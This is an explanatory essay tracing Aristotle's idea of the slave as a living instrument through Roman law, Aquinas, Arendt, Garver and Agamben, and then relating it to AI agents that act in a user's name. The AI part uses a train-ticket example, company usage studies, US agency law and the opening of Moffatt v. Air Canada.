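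An owner was liable for his slave manager's debts because he had appointed him to do a certain kind of work, not because the manager was a slave. Gaius applies the same rule to a son, a free man and a slave borrowed from someone else (4.71). In this respect, Roman jurists treated the slave manager as an agent with judgement of his own, but his gains went to his owner, who also had to pay his business debts. An agent in modern law can often make a contract directly between his principal and somebody else, but in Rome the deal was still the slave's, and the praetor allowed the merchant to sue the owner as well.

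In lawsuits, free men had to take specific steps before one man's act could count as another's. A party could appoint a representative, a *cognitor*, by speaking a set form of words in front of his opponent. Gaius says that the principal was then identified with the *cognitor*, whose acts counted as the principal's own (4.97–98). A *procurator*, whom the principal appointed informally, had to give security that the principal would ratify what he did, because otherwise the principal might sue again over the same claim. A slave, by contrast, needed no appointment to acquire goods for his master, because the master owned him.

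There is no sign that Gaius took any of this from Aristotle. His reasons concern an owner's power and fairness to creditors, and most of the rules apply equally to sons, whom Aristotle would not have called slaves. Gaius begins his law of persons by dividing all human beings into free people and slaves (1.9), although he also lists a slave among physical things alongside land, clothes and gold. The footnote in Anno Urbis, by contrast, goes directly from Aristotle's phrase to the statement that a slave in Roman law was a thing and not a person. The jurist Florentinus defined slavery as an institution of the law common to all peoples that subjects a person to someone else's ownership contrary to nature. He agreed with the unnamed critics in *Politics* I.3 that slavery is contrary to nature, but did not conclude, as they did, that it was unjust.

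### The hand, the staff and the priest

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), an Italian friar who taught in Paris and Italy, read the *Politics* in a Latin translation that his fellow Dominican William of Moerbeke had recently made. In his commentary, he explains what each part of Aristotle's definition of the slave excludes. "Of action" excludes a craftsman's assistant, "separate" excludes a hand, and "human being" excludes an ox. "Belongs to another" excludes a free servant who works in the house for wages or because he wants to.

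In the *Summa Theologiae*, a survey of Christian theology, Aquinas uses the same idea to explain the sacraments, rites such as baptism. He held that the sacraments give people grace, the help they need for salvation, and that only God can be the source of it. To explain how a priest can give grace by pouring water and saying some words, Aquinas treats God as the principal agent and the water and the priest as instruments. An axe helps to make a bed by cutting with its own sharpness, he says, but the form of the bed comes from the carpenter's art (III.62.1). (III.62.1 means the Third Part, question 62, article 1, and II-II is the second half of the Second Part.)

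In III.62.5 Aquinas distinguishes an instrument joined to its user, such as a hand, from a separate one, such as a staff. A man moves a staff with his hand. In the same way, God's power reaches a sacrament, the separate instrument, through Christ's human nature, which is joined to God as a hand is joined to a man. Aristotle had called the slave a separable part of his master to explain whom the slave belongs to, whereas Aquinas uses the contrast between joined and separate instruments to explain how power passes from the principal agent to the instrument that produces the effect. Christ's human nature is also a living instrument with a reasoning soul, so a joined instrument need not be passive.

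The priest is separate from Christ, as a staff is from the person holding it, but Aquinas thinks that different instruments must be moved in different ways (III.18.1). A craftsman moves an axe by pushing it, a rider moves a horse through its desires, and a master moves a servant through the servant's will, by giving him an order. Aquinas cites the *Politics* and the *Ethics* when he calls the servant a living instrument. His axe, horse and servant correspond roughly to Varro's wagon, ox and slave, but he distinguishes them by how someone else moves them, not by whether they can speak.

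Aquinas also cites the *Politics* for the point that a minister is a kind of instrument (III.63.2), drawing on Aristotle's remark about the ship's lookout. Aquinas can therefore call a priest a living instrument without implying that anyone owns him.

Calling the priest an instrument helps Aquinas explain why a wicked priest can still baptise (III.64.5). An instrument works by the power of whoever uses it, so the priest's character does not affect the grace, just as water flows equally well through a lead pipe or a silver one. But the same argument seems to imply that the priest's intention does not matter either. Aquinas raises this objection in III.64.8, on the grounds that the success of an action depends on the intention of the principal agent, not on that of the instrument.

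He replies that a lifeless instrument has no intention, only the movement that the principal agent gives it. The carpenter intends to make a bed, and the axe goes where he swings it. A living instrument, such as a minister, is also moved, but he moves himself too, because he moves his limbs by his own will. He must therefore intend to put himself under the principal agent. In baptism, this means intending to do what Christ and the Church do.

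Aquinas gives another reason in the main part of the article. The same outward act can serve many purposes. Someone may pour water over a child to wash him, to cool him or as a game, so the pouring is a baptism only if the person intends it as one. He normally expresses this intention in the words he says. This argument does not depend on the priest being an instrument, and it would also apply to a carpenter's apprentice who raised his axe to cut a plank or to threaten someone.

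Aquinas considers two reasons why requiring the priest's intention might put every baptism at risk: priests' minds wander, and nobody else can see what a priest intends. He answers the first by saying that a priest who came to baptise still has that intention even if his mind drifts halfway through. On the second, he prefers the view that the priest acts in the person of the whole Church. The priest's words express the Church's intention, and this is enough unless he or the person receiving the sacrament outwardly expresses the contrary.

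This view fits awkwardly with Aquinas's reply about living instruments. If the Church's words are enough, a priest who secretly intends nothing can still baptise, and it is hard to see what his own will contributes. Aquinas may mean only that other people can assume the intention from the words. In III.64.10 he says that a priest who intends not a sacrament but a mockery does not confer one, especially if he shows it outwardly. A priest who intends to baptise for some vile purpose sins but still confers the sacrament. So Aquinas requires only that the minister intend to do the principal's act, even if his reasons for doing it are terrible.

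### Servants who move themselves

Aquinas makes the same point about ordinary servants in II-II.50.2, where he asks whether the practical wisdom that concerns a city belongs only to rulers. He says that masters move slaves, and rulers move subjects, by command. Lifeless things and animals without reason do not direct themselves, so whether they go the right way depends on whoever moves them. Human beings, even slaves, obey commands by moving themselves through free will, so they need some practical wisdom of their own to obey well. For example, a cook whose master orders dinner for ten still has to decide what to buy and when to light the fire.

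This is a considerable change from Aristotle, who denied that natural slaves can deliberate. In II-II.47.12 Aquinas tries to keep Aristotle's claim by restricting it. He says that a slave does not deliberate insofar as he is a slave, because he is then his master's instrument, but does deliberate insofar as he is a rational animal. The distinction resembles Aristotle's answer about friendship with a slave and has the same weakness. The cook who buys the fish is one person, and he needs his judgement to do his work as a slave.

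Aquinas's account of the minister is more successful because the minister's judgement and will are part of what makes him a living instrument. Aristotle had asked for whose sake the slave works and to whom he belongs. Aquinas adds that a human instrument must intend to serve the principal, at least if his act is to count as the principal's in the way a baptism counts as Christ's. He does not apply this condition to trade, where it would make a difference. Under Roman law, if the slave Stichus buys oil meaning to keep it for himself, his master Titius still owns it. The jurist Paul came closer to Aquinas on free representatives. He wrote that a procurator who takes possession of something in his own name, not intending merely to lend his services, does not acquire it for his principal.

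A priest becomes an instrument only by putting himself under the principal agent, which he can refuse to do, whereas a slave in Aristotle's account belongs wholly to his master whether he wants to or not. Aquinas did not conclude that slavery was wrong. He thought it could be useful for one man to serve a wiser one, although he traced the arrangement to the law common to all peoples and not to nature simply considered (II-II.57.3). But he denied that a slave belongs wholly to his master. He agreed with the Roman philosopher Seneca that a master owns the slave's body and not his mind. He also held that no human being has to obey another in the inner movements of the will, and that a slave does not need his master's permission to marry (II-II.104.5).

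## Modern readings of what the slave does

Aquinas noticed that a slave who obeys an order moves himself. Aristotle's definition calls the slave an instrument of his master's action but does not explain what the slave himself is doing when he moves. Modern readers have described this activity as a substitute for machinery, labour, incomplete action or pure use. Most of these readings depend on a few words in I.4 and I.5, so readers can check them against the Greek.

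### Slaves and machines

In *Philosophy and the Machine*, Bradley reconstructs a debate among French writers between 1897 and 1948 about why the Greeks, who could build Archimedes' catapult, did not go on to build steam engines. The sociologist Alfred Espinas, who began the debate, hardly mentioned slaves, and thought that slavery had spread only once crafts were advanced enough to divide free men's work from servile work. In 1912 Paul Louis, a historian and trade unionist, called slavery the basis of the ancient economy, but he also blamed the lack of machines on weak demand, sparse population and bad transport.

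Pierre-Maxim Schuhl, a historian of philosophy, set out the theory explicitly in 1938. He argued that slaves were cheap and plentiful "living machines", so nobody needed to build other ones, and that free men's contempt for manual work made them even less likely to try. French writers called the result a *blocage*, or blockage. Alexandre Koyré, a historian of science, replied that many free citizens also worked for a living and that slaves did not do all the manual work. He attributed the blockage to Greek thought, arguing that mathematicians did not apply their science, craftsmen worked by trial and error, and nobody had a physics that applied exact geometry to things on earth.

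Bradley also discusses Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on Hegel in the 1930s. Kojève thought a slave was someone who had submitted when he could have risked death, and who therefore remained an animal until he took that risk. Bradley points out that even Aristotle accepted that slaves were human.

The historian Serafina Cuomo made the most damaging objection in 2007, that the theory assumes technology develops in one direction unless something stops it. Without that assumption, there is no blockage to explain. *Politics* I.4 does not support the theory either. Aristotle says that masters would need no slaves if shuttles wove by themselves, but he does not say why such shuttles did not exist, or that slavery prevented anyone from inventing them.

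Schuhl's phrase also misclassifies Aristotle's slave. A machine that replaces a weaver is an instrument of production, but Aristotle calls the slave a *ktema*, a possession, and contrasts possessions with instruments of production. Bradley translates the Greek phrase as "living tool", which hides this contrast. The French writers were asking about the Greek economy, in which many slaves did make things, so their debate explains little about the slave who assists with action.

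### Arendt and the labour of slaves

Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958), divides what people do into labour, work and action. Labour meets the needs of the body. People consume its results almost immediately, so it leaves nothing behind and has to be done again the next day. Work makes lasting things, such as tables and houses. Action is what people do and say among themselves, without making anything. A slave who bakes bread is labouring, a mason who builds an oven is working, and a citizen who argues in the Assembly about the price of grain is acting.

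She admits that the distinction between labour and work is unusual and that hardly any earlier thinker used it. Her main evidence is that European languages have two unrelated words for what looks like one activity, such as the Greek *ponein* ("to labour") and *ergazesthai* ("to work"). But she also notes that the Greeks said slaves "work with their bodies", using *ergazesthai* where her theory would lead us to expect *ponein*.

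Arendt thinks modern historians are mistaken that the Greeks despised manual work because slaves did it. She argues that the Greeks already thought it slavish to serve the needs of life, because nobody is free to do without food or warmth, and that they acquired slaves so that other people would have to do it. She concludes that ancient slavery, unlike later slavery, was an attempt to remove labour from human life, not a way of getting cheap labour or profit. She cites the opening of I.4, where Aristotle says that people can neither live nor live well without necessities, and explains that owning slaves was the human way to master necessity. Adam Smith had complained that household servants leave nothing behind them, and Arendt answers that ancient household slaves left behind "their masters' freedom".

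This claim is false of Athens, where rich men profited from slaves in workshops and mines. It is a much better reading of I.4, where Aristotle's examples are a coat and a bed and he does not mention income. A master gains time and comfort from a slave who makes his bed.

Arendt's idea of labour also helps with the slave cook, who is awkward for Aristotle because by the test in I.4 he is producing a dinner. For Arendt the cook is labouring, because the family will have eaten the dinner by nightfall. But she is asking how long the result lasts, whereas Aristotle asks whether anything comes about besides the use. On her test, a slave who weaves a cloak for her master is working, not labouring, even though she never leaves the house.

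Her interpretation of "life is action" is less convincing. She notes that Aristotle's word for life is *bios*, and takes it to mean a life of events that could later be told as a story, in contrast to *zoe*, which is merely being alive. She quotes Aristotle as saying that this life "somehow is a kind of *praxis*". But the Greek, *Ho de bios praxis, ou poiesis, estin*, means "life is action, not production", and contains neither "somehow" nor "a kind of". Her reading agrees with another passage, reproduced by For Work / Against Work, in which she says that labour was the slave's way of life and that Aristotle excluded it from the lives a man could choose in freedom.

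She is right about the word, but few biographies would mention a coat or a bed. The argument of I.4 requires *bios* to include ordinary daily conduct, because a slave who makes a bed assists with daily conduct and not with memorable deeds.

I.4 also contradicts what Arendt says about the slave's humanity. She thinks Aristotle refused the word "men" to people wholly subject to necessity, and that a slave's "nature" changed with his status. But Aristotle's definition at the end of I.4 calls the natural slave an *anthropos*, a human being, while he is still a slave. Christiaens (2018), in *Aristotle's Anthropological Machine and Slavery*, adds that on her account slavery is a misfortune that befalls some people by chance. A misfortune cannot supply the fixed criterion Aristotle was looking for to show who is a slave by nature.

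### Garver and incomplete action

The American philosopher Eugene Garver keeps to Aristotle's own pair of terms. His article *Aristotle's Natural Slaves* (1994) treats the natural slave's actions as incomplete because their end lies in someone else.

Suppose a man is keeping money for a friend and sends his slave to return it. The slave makes nothing, so this is not production. The master has decided to return the money because that is just, and he achieves his end when his friend receives it. The slave, if he is the kind of person Aristotle describes, carries the money because his master told him to. He may understand that it is just to return deposits, but he did not choose to return this one for that reason. The errand is a just action because of the master's choice and his reason for making it.

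This differs from the incompleteness in the *Metaphysics*, where a walk is incomplete until the walker arrives. If the master had carried the deposit himself, his walk would also have been incomplete until he arrived, but its end would have been his own. In Garver's *Confronting Aristotle's Ethics*, acting well means turning incomplete processes into complete activities, and some actions with valuable results are also worth doing for their own sake. A natural slave who returns the deposit could bring about the same result as his master, but the just action would be his master's.

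The theory supplies the link that I.5 lacks between action and the slave's inability to deliberate. A person who could not deliberate could not choose, and so could take part only in other people's actions. But a shoe is good if it fits and lasts, whatever the shoemaker thought about the purpose of his life, so a natural slave under a foreman might produce a complete shoe though he could never perform a complete action. We might then expect him to be better suited to a workshop than to household service, which is the opposite of what Aristotle concludes in I.4.

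A free messenger can also serve someone else's end, as a hired man does when he carries the purse for his employer. Garver could answer that the hired man took the job for a purpose of his own, perhaps to feed his children, while a natural slave has no plan of life that the errand could be part of. That is a fair reply, but it means the difference between them lies in their lives as a whole and does not show in the errand.

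If the end of the slave's actions lies in the master, their worth depends on what the master wants. Garver (2006), in *Aristotle and the Will to Power*, argues that for Aristotle a good city and a good character can permanently solve the problem of slavishness, but the problem of mastery never goes away. The desire to dominate comes from the same source in the soul as the desire for friendship and for political life among equals. A master who enjoys being obeyed might send his slave across the city and back just to be obeyed, and the errand would have no worthwhile end even in the master.

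### Agamben and the use of the body

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben goes further and denies that what the slave does is action at all. His book *The Use of Bodies* (2014) is the last volume of *Homo Sacer*, a series he began in 1995 about what he calls "bare life", the life of people whom a legal order excludes from its protection but keeps in its power. De Boer (2023), in *The Figure of the Slave as an Ethical Paradigm*, explains how this idea applies to Greek slaves, who had no part in the city although its law upheld their masters' power over them.

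Agamben begins by comparing two passages from Aristotle. In the *Ethics*, Aristotle identifies the *ergon*, or characteristic work, of a human being as the activity of the soul in accordance with reason. In *Politics* I.5 (1254b17–19), he says that natural slaves are people whose work is "the use of the body". Agamben thinks the second passage describes another way of being human, which Aristotle did not mean to recommend and which Western philosophy has neglected ever since.

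Agamben explains "use" through the coat and the bed in I.4. *Intimacies of Exile* (Lilley 2016), a review of the book, quotes him as saying that using a slave's body resembles using a bed or clothing, not a spool or a plectrum. The slave therefore produces nothing. He does not act either, because an action has its end in itself and belongs to the person who chooses it, while whatever the slave does belongs to his master. Agamben calls this kind of life "reducible neither to labor, nor to production, nor to praxis", which also rules out Arendt's category of labor.

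Agamben concludes that the slave has no work that defines him. Building defines a carpenter and governing defines a statesman, but a slave may cook, mend the roof or watch the children, depending on what his master wants. Agamben describes him as *argos*, "without work". Aristotle uses the same word in the *Ethics* when he asks whether human beings might have no work at all. He expects his readers to find the idea absurd, but Agamben doesn't think it is.

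He then tries to free this idea of use from slavery. He argues that a master who uses the slave's body as if it were his own blurs the boundary between the two bodies. He draws on the Greek verb *chresthai*, "to use", which is neither active nor passive in form. De Boer gives the example of a guitarist, who uses the guitar but is also affected by it, since it makes some sounds easy and others impossible. Use of this kind does not place the user over the thing used, as a subject over an object.

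Agamben claims that use between human beings was originally reciprocal, and that the harm began when law fixed one person as the user and the other as the used. He wants to recover use without ownership. His models include Paul's advice to the Corinthians that people who buy things should live as though they did not possess them, and the Franciscan friars, who gave up property and claimed only the use of what they needed. The slave is a similar case because he handles things all day but owns none of them.

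On this view, the good life does not consist in carrying out a task that nature or the city has set for human beings. Agamben calls its central feature "inoperativity", which Prozorov, in *Living a la Mode*, distinguishes from idleness. A person who lives this way still cooks, walks and talks, but does not treat any of these as the purpose of his life.

Bradley shows that Agamben also revives the French debate. Agamben thinks slavery did hold back machines for a time, once it had become a legal institution. Slaves and machines had a similar purpose, to free some people from necessity so that they could live a fully human life, which for the Greeks meant politics. Contrary to what the theory of the blockage would suggest, modern machines did not end slavery, and Agamben believes they have produced a new form of it.

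### Whether Aristotle's text supports Agamben

In the Greek of I.5, the sentence that Agamben relies on describes people "whose *ergon* is the use of the body", so Aristotle does give the slave a work. Agamben might reply that a use is not a work in the ordinary sense because it leaves nothing behind. But Aristotle did not think that every work leaves something behind. In the ninth book of the *Metaphysics* he says that the use is sometimes the final thing, as seeing is for sight. The slave's work is a humble one on Aristotle's theory, but it defines him in the way that building defines the carpenter.

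Aristotle also leaves no room in I.4 for something that is neither production nor action, because he counts an instrument as one for action if using it yields no product. In the passage Lilley quotes, Agamben says that we must understand the use of the slave in a "practical" sense, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it is not *praxis*. He could reply that I.4 classifies the slave as an instrument and leaves open what the slave is doing. That is true, but he would then have to find his third category somewhere else.

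Agamben also adds the plectrum to the productive instruments, although by Aristotle's test it belongs with the coat. Lilley quotes Agamben as finding in the slave a kind of use "entirely independent of an end". But in I.4 a possession is an instrument *pros zoen*, "for life", and the slave assists with things *pros ten praxin*, "for action". The preposition *pros* marks what they are for. People use a bed to sleep, even though it makes no product.

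Ownership is the largest difficulty for Agamben's reading. Aristotle defines the slave as a possession who belongs wholly (*holos*) to his master. A slave who lays out a cloak uses something he does not own, but only because another man owns both him and the cloak. In I.7 Aristotle also says that a master is a master by using slaves, so the verb Agamben relies on, *chresthai*, there describes something only the master does to the slave.

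In 2006, eight years before *The Use of Bodies* appeared, the French literary scholar Laurent Dubreuil made a similar complaint about the first volume of *Homo Sacer*. According to Christiaens, Dubreuil accused Agamben of "a philology for show", intended for readers who cannot check it. In that volume, Agamben contrasts *zoe*, the life that all living things share, with *bios*, a political life that only human beings lead. But Aristotle gives animals a *bios* in the *History of Animals* and calls bees political, and Christiaens concedes both points. I.4 also supports Dubreuil, since Aristotle moves from *zoe* to *bios* there within a single argument and does not seem to think he has changed the subject.

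Christiaens nevertheless thinks that part of Agamben's theory survives. Aristotle distinguishes the voice of animals, which expresses pleasure and pain, from human speech, which also concerns what is just. Human beings must develop this capacity through habit and choice to live well. On Christiaens's reading, a natural slave has the capacity but can never make it his own, so his acts form his master's character, not his own, just as a bed acquires no habits from the person who sleeps in it. This explains why Aristotle keeps comparing slaves to animals while insisting that they are human.

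But the comparison with the bed goes too far. In I.13 Aristotle allows the slave a little virtue, which a bed cannot have, and says that the master should be the cause of it. Christiaens also admits that his reading cannot explain why Aristotle recommends offering slaves their freedom.

### The slave as a model, and a rival account of usefulness

Agamben's idea of use might be a good one even if he misreads Aristotle, and De Boer defends it on these grounds. De Boer argues that if we see in enslaved people only a degradation that must never happen again, we go on measuring human life by what masters have and slaves lack. Agamben aims to find what is human in lives that the law has stripped of dignity and possessions, and to question the assumption that in a good society everybody would be a master. De Boer distinguishes "the slave", a figure in philosophy, from "enslaved people", who actually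 lived, and says that Agamben writes almost entirely about the figure.

That distinction has also drawn objections. Tom Frost and Jennifer Glancy, whom De Boer cites, object that Agamben sets aside the cruelty of slavery and the suffering of its victims to use the slave in an argument. Others complain that he ignores the Atlantic slave trade. De Boer accepts much of this, and agrees that Agamben gives no historical evidence that there was ever a time when people used one another reciprocally. The reply is that Agamben is describing a possibility in human life, not a past event.

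The reply works for the guitarist but not for the blurring of bodies. Agamben cites the ancient idea that a man who had sex with his slave was in effect using his own body. The slave experienced no such blurring, and an Athenian owner could abuse her with impunity because the law counted her body as his. An idea of use that starts from the master's experience is a strange basis for criticising masters. De Boer is also frustrated that Agamben never says whether people who adopted his way of living could form a community that would keep slavery from returning.

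Bradshaw (2021) argues in *The Use of Humans* that people can be useful to one another without anyone being a slave. Economists treat usefulness as a relation between a consumer and an object, such as a buyer's preference for one basket of goods over another, which leaves out how people are useful to each other. Bradshaw finds a better account in Aristotle and Marx, and distinguishes two kinds of human usefulness. Usefulness is "determinate" when the end is fixed in advance, which harms people who have no say in fixing it. It is "indeterminate" when people keep questioning what they are useful for as they work out a common purpose. A slave whose master sends him to clear a field has a determinate use. Neighbours who will do the work themselves, and who meet to decide whether to clear the field or leave it for grazing, are useful to one another in the indeterminate way.

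Bradshaw groups Agamben with Arendt as thinkers who want to escape from usefulness. That description fits Arendt better, since Agamben wants to rescue the idea of use and objects to ownership and fixed ends. Agamben would prefer to replace the master's end with use that has no final end, while Bradshaw would let the people concerned decide on a new end together. The neighbours' field supports Bradshaw's view, because the neighbours have to do something with it. *Politics* I.4 gives a clear case of determinate usefulness but no example of the indeterminate kind. Aristotle comes closer to one when he says that speech exists to make clear what is useful and harmful, and therefore what is just and unjust.

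### Where the Greek decides

Arendt, Garver and Agamben agree that what the slave does serves his master's life, that the slave does not set its end, and that making things does not define him. They disagree about the right term for what he does. I.4 is of limited help on this question, because Aristotle calls the slave a possession, an instrument and an assistant but never uses a verb for what the slave does.

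The chapter's last words define a possession as an *organon praktikon*, which must mean an instrument "for action", as in Macmillan's version, "an instrument intended for the purpose of action". *Praktikos* can also mean "able to act", and the translation on the website Classical Wisdom, "an instrument of action", allows that meaning. But the phrase covers every possession, including coats and beds, which do nothing by themselves. Aristotle is using it to say what the slave is for, so it doesn't describe what the slave does.

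Garver's reading is compatible with this, since an errand whose end is in the master is certainly for the master's action. Calling the errand itself an incomplete action is Garver's own addition, though a reasonable one. Agamben's third category conflicts with Aristotle's division of instruments into two classes, and Arendt's account of the slave's humanity conflicts with Aristotle's word *anthropos*. The slave cook does not fit I.4 whether we call his cooking labour (Arendt), incomplete action (Garver) or use (Agamben).

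## AI agents that act in a person's name

A slave who returns a deposit for his master carries out an errand that someone else chose, and people can now send software on errands too. An AI agent is a software system that takes steps in other systems towards a goal someone has given it. It is usually built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to its input. Some agents write computer code, and others answer customers' questions or shop. When an agent buys something with a person's account and card, the seller treats the purchase as that person's own.

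### Buying a train ticket

Suppose Ana lives in Philadelphia and has to be in Boston by noon on Friday. She opens a travel company's app and asks its agent to buy the cheapest train ticket that will get her there in time, for no more than $150. She sets a goal and two limits, and leaves the choice of train, seat and type of fare to the agent.

The agent also needs access to Ana's accounts. She has already logged in to the railway's website, which has her card on file, so an agent that works inside her browser can use the account and the card without knowing her password. Other agents reach a service such as an email account through a connection that the user switches on once. Either way, the access usually allows more than the errand requires, so an agent sent to buy one ticket to Boston could also buy ten to Chicago.

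The agent then works in a cycle, which *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) describes in its usual form. The model makes a plan, the software carries out an action, and the model receives the result and revises the plan if necessary. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains how the agent clicks a button. The code around the model turns the web page into text and gives each button and box an identifier. The model replies with the identifier of the button it has selected, and the code presses that button. Other agents work from an image of the page and give the position on the screen. In Ana's case, the model receives a list of Friday's trains, selects the 6:10, receives the next page, and continues until it reaches the payment page, a sequence that nobody at the travel company wrote out beforehand.

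Depending on the product, the agent may stop before paying to show Ana the train and the price. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already on the market, contrasts OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which asks for approval before sensitive operations, with the agent built into Perplexity's browser Comet, which carried on by itself once the user had started it. If Ana approves the 6:10 at $128, she has chosen that purchase about as directly as if she had pressed the button, but if the agent pays without asking, she has chosen only the errand and not the particular train or price.

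The railway charges Ana's card and issues a ticket in her name. She may never have seen its website, and the railway may not know that software filled in the form.

### Who controls which part

At least three parties influence the purchase. The developer trains the model, which influences which requests the model refuses and how often it asks questions. The developer also usually owns the model and can replace or withdraw it. The travel company deploys the agent. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives along with Ana's request, chooses which websites the agent can reach, and decides whether the agent must stop before paying. Ana controls her account, her card and the request, and she can interrupt the agent, but she owns neither the model nor the app. The railway, as the seller, owns the website and sets its terms.

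One company often has two of these roles. Perplexity makes Comet and also offers it to the public, and Anthropic does the same with Claude Code, a coding agent built on its model Claude. But even then the user and the company control different things. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much people control. In a multi-step agent, people decide which functions exist, and the system determines which to use, when and how. For Ana's ticket, the people who decided which functions exist work for the travel company and the developer, and she never chose whether the agent should be able to pay.

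Users have some influence over how closely they supervise an agent. Claude Code normally asks for permission before each action, but users can turn this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in rather than by approving each step. Its data come almost entirely from software work, where a user can run the code to check it. Ana can check the price of her ticket at a glance, but she would have to repeat the search to find out whether the agent missed a cheaper train.

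### What people use agents for

The largest studies come from companies that sell agents, and their results differ greatly because their products do. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who had built their own software on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

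Counting calls overstates the share of coding, as Anthropic acknowledges. An agent that edits a program may make hundreds of calls, while one that books a table may need only a few. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The researchers found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit.

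OpenAI's Codex is also mainly a coding agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that its weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. But among people with personal accounts who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of people with business accounts. Automated classifiers sorted the requests of a 4% sample of these users, and the most common categories all concerned software. Johnston and colleagues call this use "delegated production", because people ask Codex to do work, not just to give advice. In a much smaller sample of personal accounts, 2.1% of users in December 2025 made at least one request that the classifier estimated would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%.

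People used Comet quite differently. Yang and colleagues at Harvard and Perplexity classified every request that 100,000 randomly chosen users made to Comet's agent between July and October 2025. They counted only requests for which the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, which excluded ordinary web searches. The largest category was schoolwork and other courses, at 12.9% of requests. Shopping made up 10.0%, research 7.9%, email 5.7% and programming 3.7%. About 55% of requests were for personal purposes.

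The study also separates requests to look for something from requests to complete a transaction or send a message. The table gives figures for five kinds of errand. One request can involve several tasks, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Errand | Share of all requests | Of these, asked the agent to search | Of these, asked for the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying goods | 8.9% | 72% | Purchase: 5% or less |
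| Email | 5.7% | 49% | Sending: 10% |
| Flights and other transport | 2.7% | 93% | Booking: 10% |
| Lodging | 1.8% | 93% | Booking: 6% |
| Restaurants | 0.4% | 74% | Booking: 25% |

Ana's request is therefore unusual, since only 0.26% of all requests to Comet's agent were to book a flight or other transport. Most people who used it for travel wanted a list of options and presumably did the booking themselves, so the agent did nothing in their name that a railway or airline would have to honour.

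### What company data cannot show

Each company has usage data only for its own product. Comet was new in 2025 and attracted people who like new technology. Yang and colleagues also left out business customers. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but even a larger sample of coding sessions gives little evidence about shopping. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that the published research mostly concerns American platforms, with little evidence about Chinese ones.

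The categories are also rough. When Yang and colleagues tested their classifier on 1,000 requests, it matched the reference label for the task 81% of the time. The classifier labels what a user wanted, so a request to book a train counts as a booking even if the payment failed. Similarly, Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders are real or part of a test. None of the figures shows how often an agent bought the wrong thing or did something its user would have refused.

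These companies also have an interest in the results. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, a follow-up by Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, found that Perplexity's newer agent did 26 minutes of autonomous work per session, compared with 33 seconds for its search product on nearly identical requests. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* notes that three of the four authors work for Perplexity and that the data are the company's own. Two of the academics on the Codex study were paid contractors for OpenAI. The numbers may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them against the original records.

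Independent studies are smaller. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed how companies marketed 102 agents and then watched 31 people try typical tasks on two of them, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities often did not match their expectations. The study is too small to establish how common such problems are, but it does show what happens between a person's request and the result, which the company figures leave out.

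### Agents and instruments in American law

Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than software companies do. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American case law, doesn't bind courts, but they often follow it. It defines agency as a relationship of trust that arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other agrees to do so. If Ana asks her friend Ben to buy her a train ticket and he accepts, Ben is her agent. When he buys it as she asked, the contract is between Ana and the railway. Ben also owes her loyalty, so he may not secretly choose a more expensive train to earn a commission from the railway.

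A computer program cannot be an agent under this definition, because it is not a person and cannot agree to anything. The drafters write in a comment that, "at present", "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument. So in law, Ana buys the ticket herself, using the software.

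The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a human reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or what terms they reached. A person and an electronic agent can also form one. The railway therefore cannot get out of the sale merely because no clerk saw it, and Ana cannot get out of it merely because she did not see the payment page.

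In their official comment, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it. They reason that this person is generally responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and left it to the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

The difference between Ben and the software matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the ticket costs $310, but Ana set a limit of $150. If Ben bought it, he exceeded his authority. The railway can hold Ana to the purchase only if something she said or did gave it good reason to think Ben had her permission, or if she accepts the purchase afterwards. Otherwise the railway has a claim against Ben. If the software bought it, the railway has no human agent to claim against. Ana used an instrument that went wrong, and the railway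 sold a ticket to a customer with a valid account and card, so she probably has to pay unless the railway had reason to know of the mistake.

Section 10 of the Act lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct them. The wording covers a person's own slip, such as typing 11 tickets instead of 1, but not a mistake by software acting for her. Ana would have to claim against the travel company, whose terms may limit what she can recover. Section 14 establishes that software can form a contract, but not who should bear the cost when the software doesn't follow its instructions.

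### An airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot used by the seller. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out such claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took it to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims.

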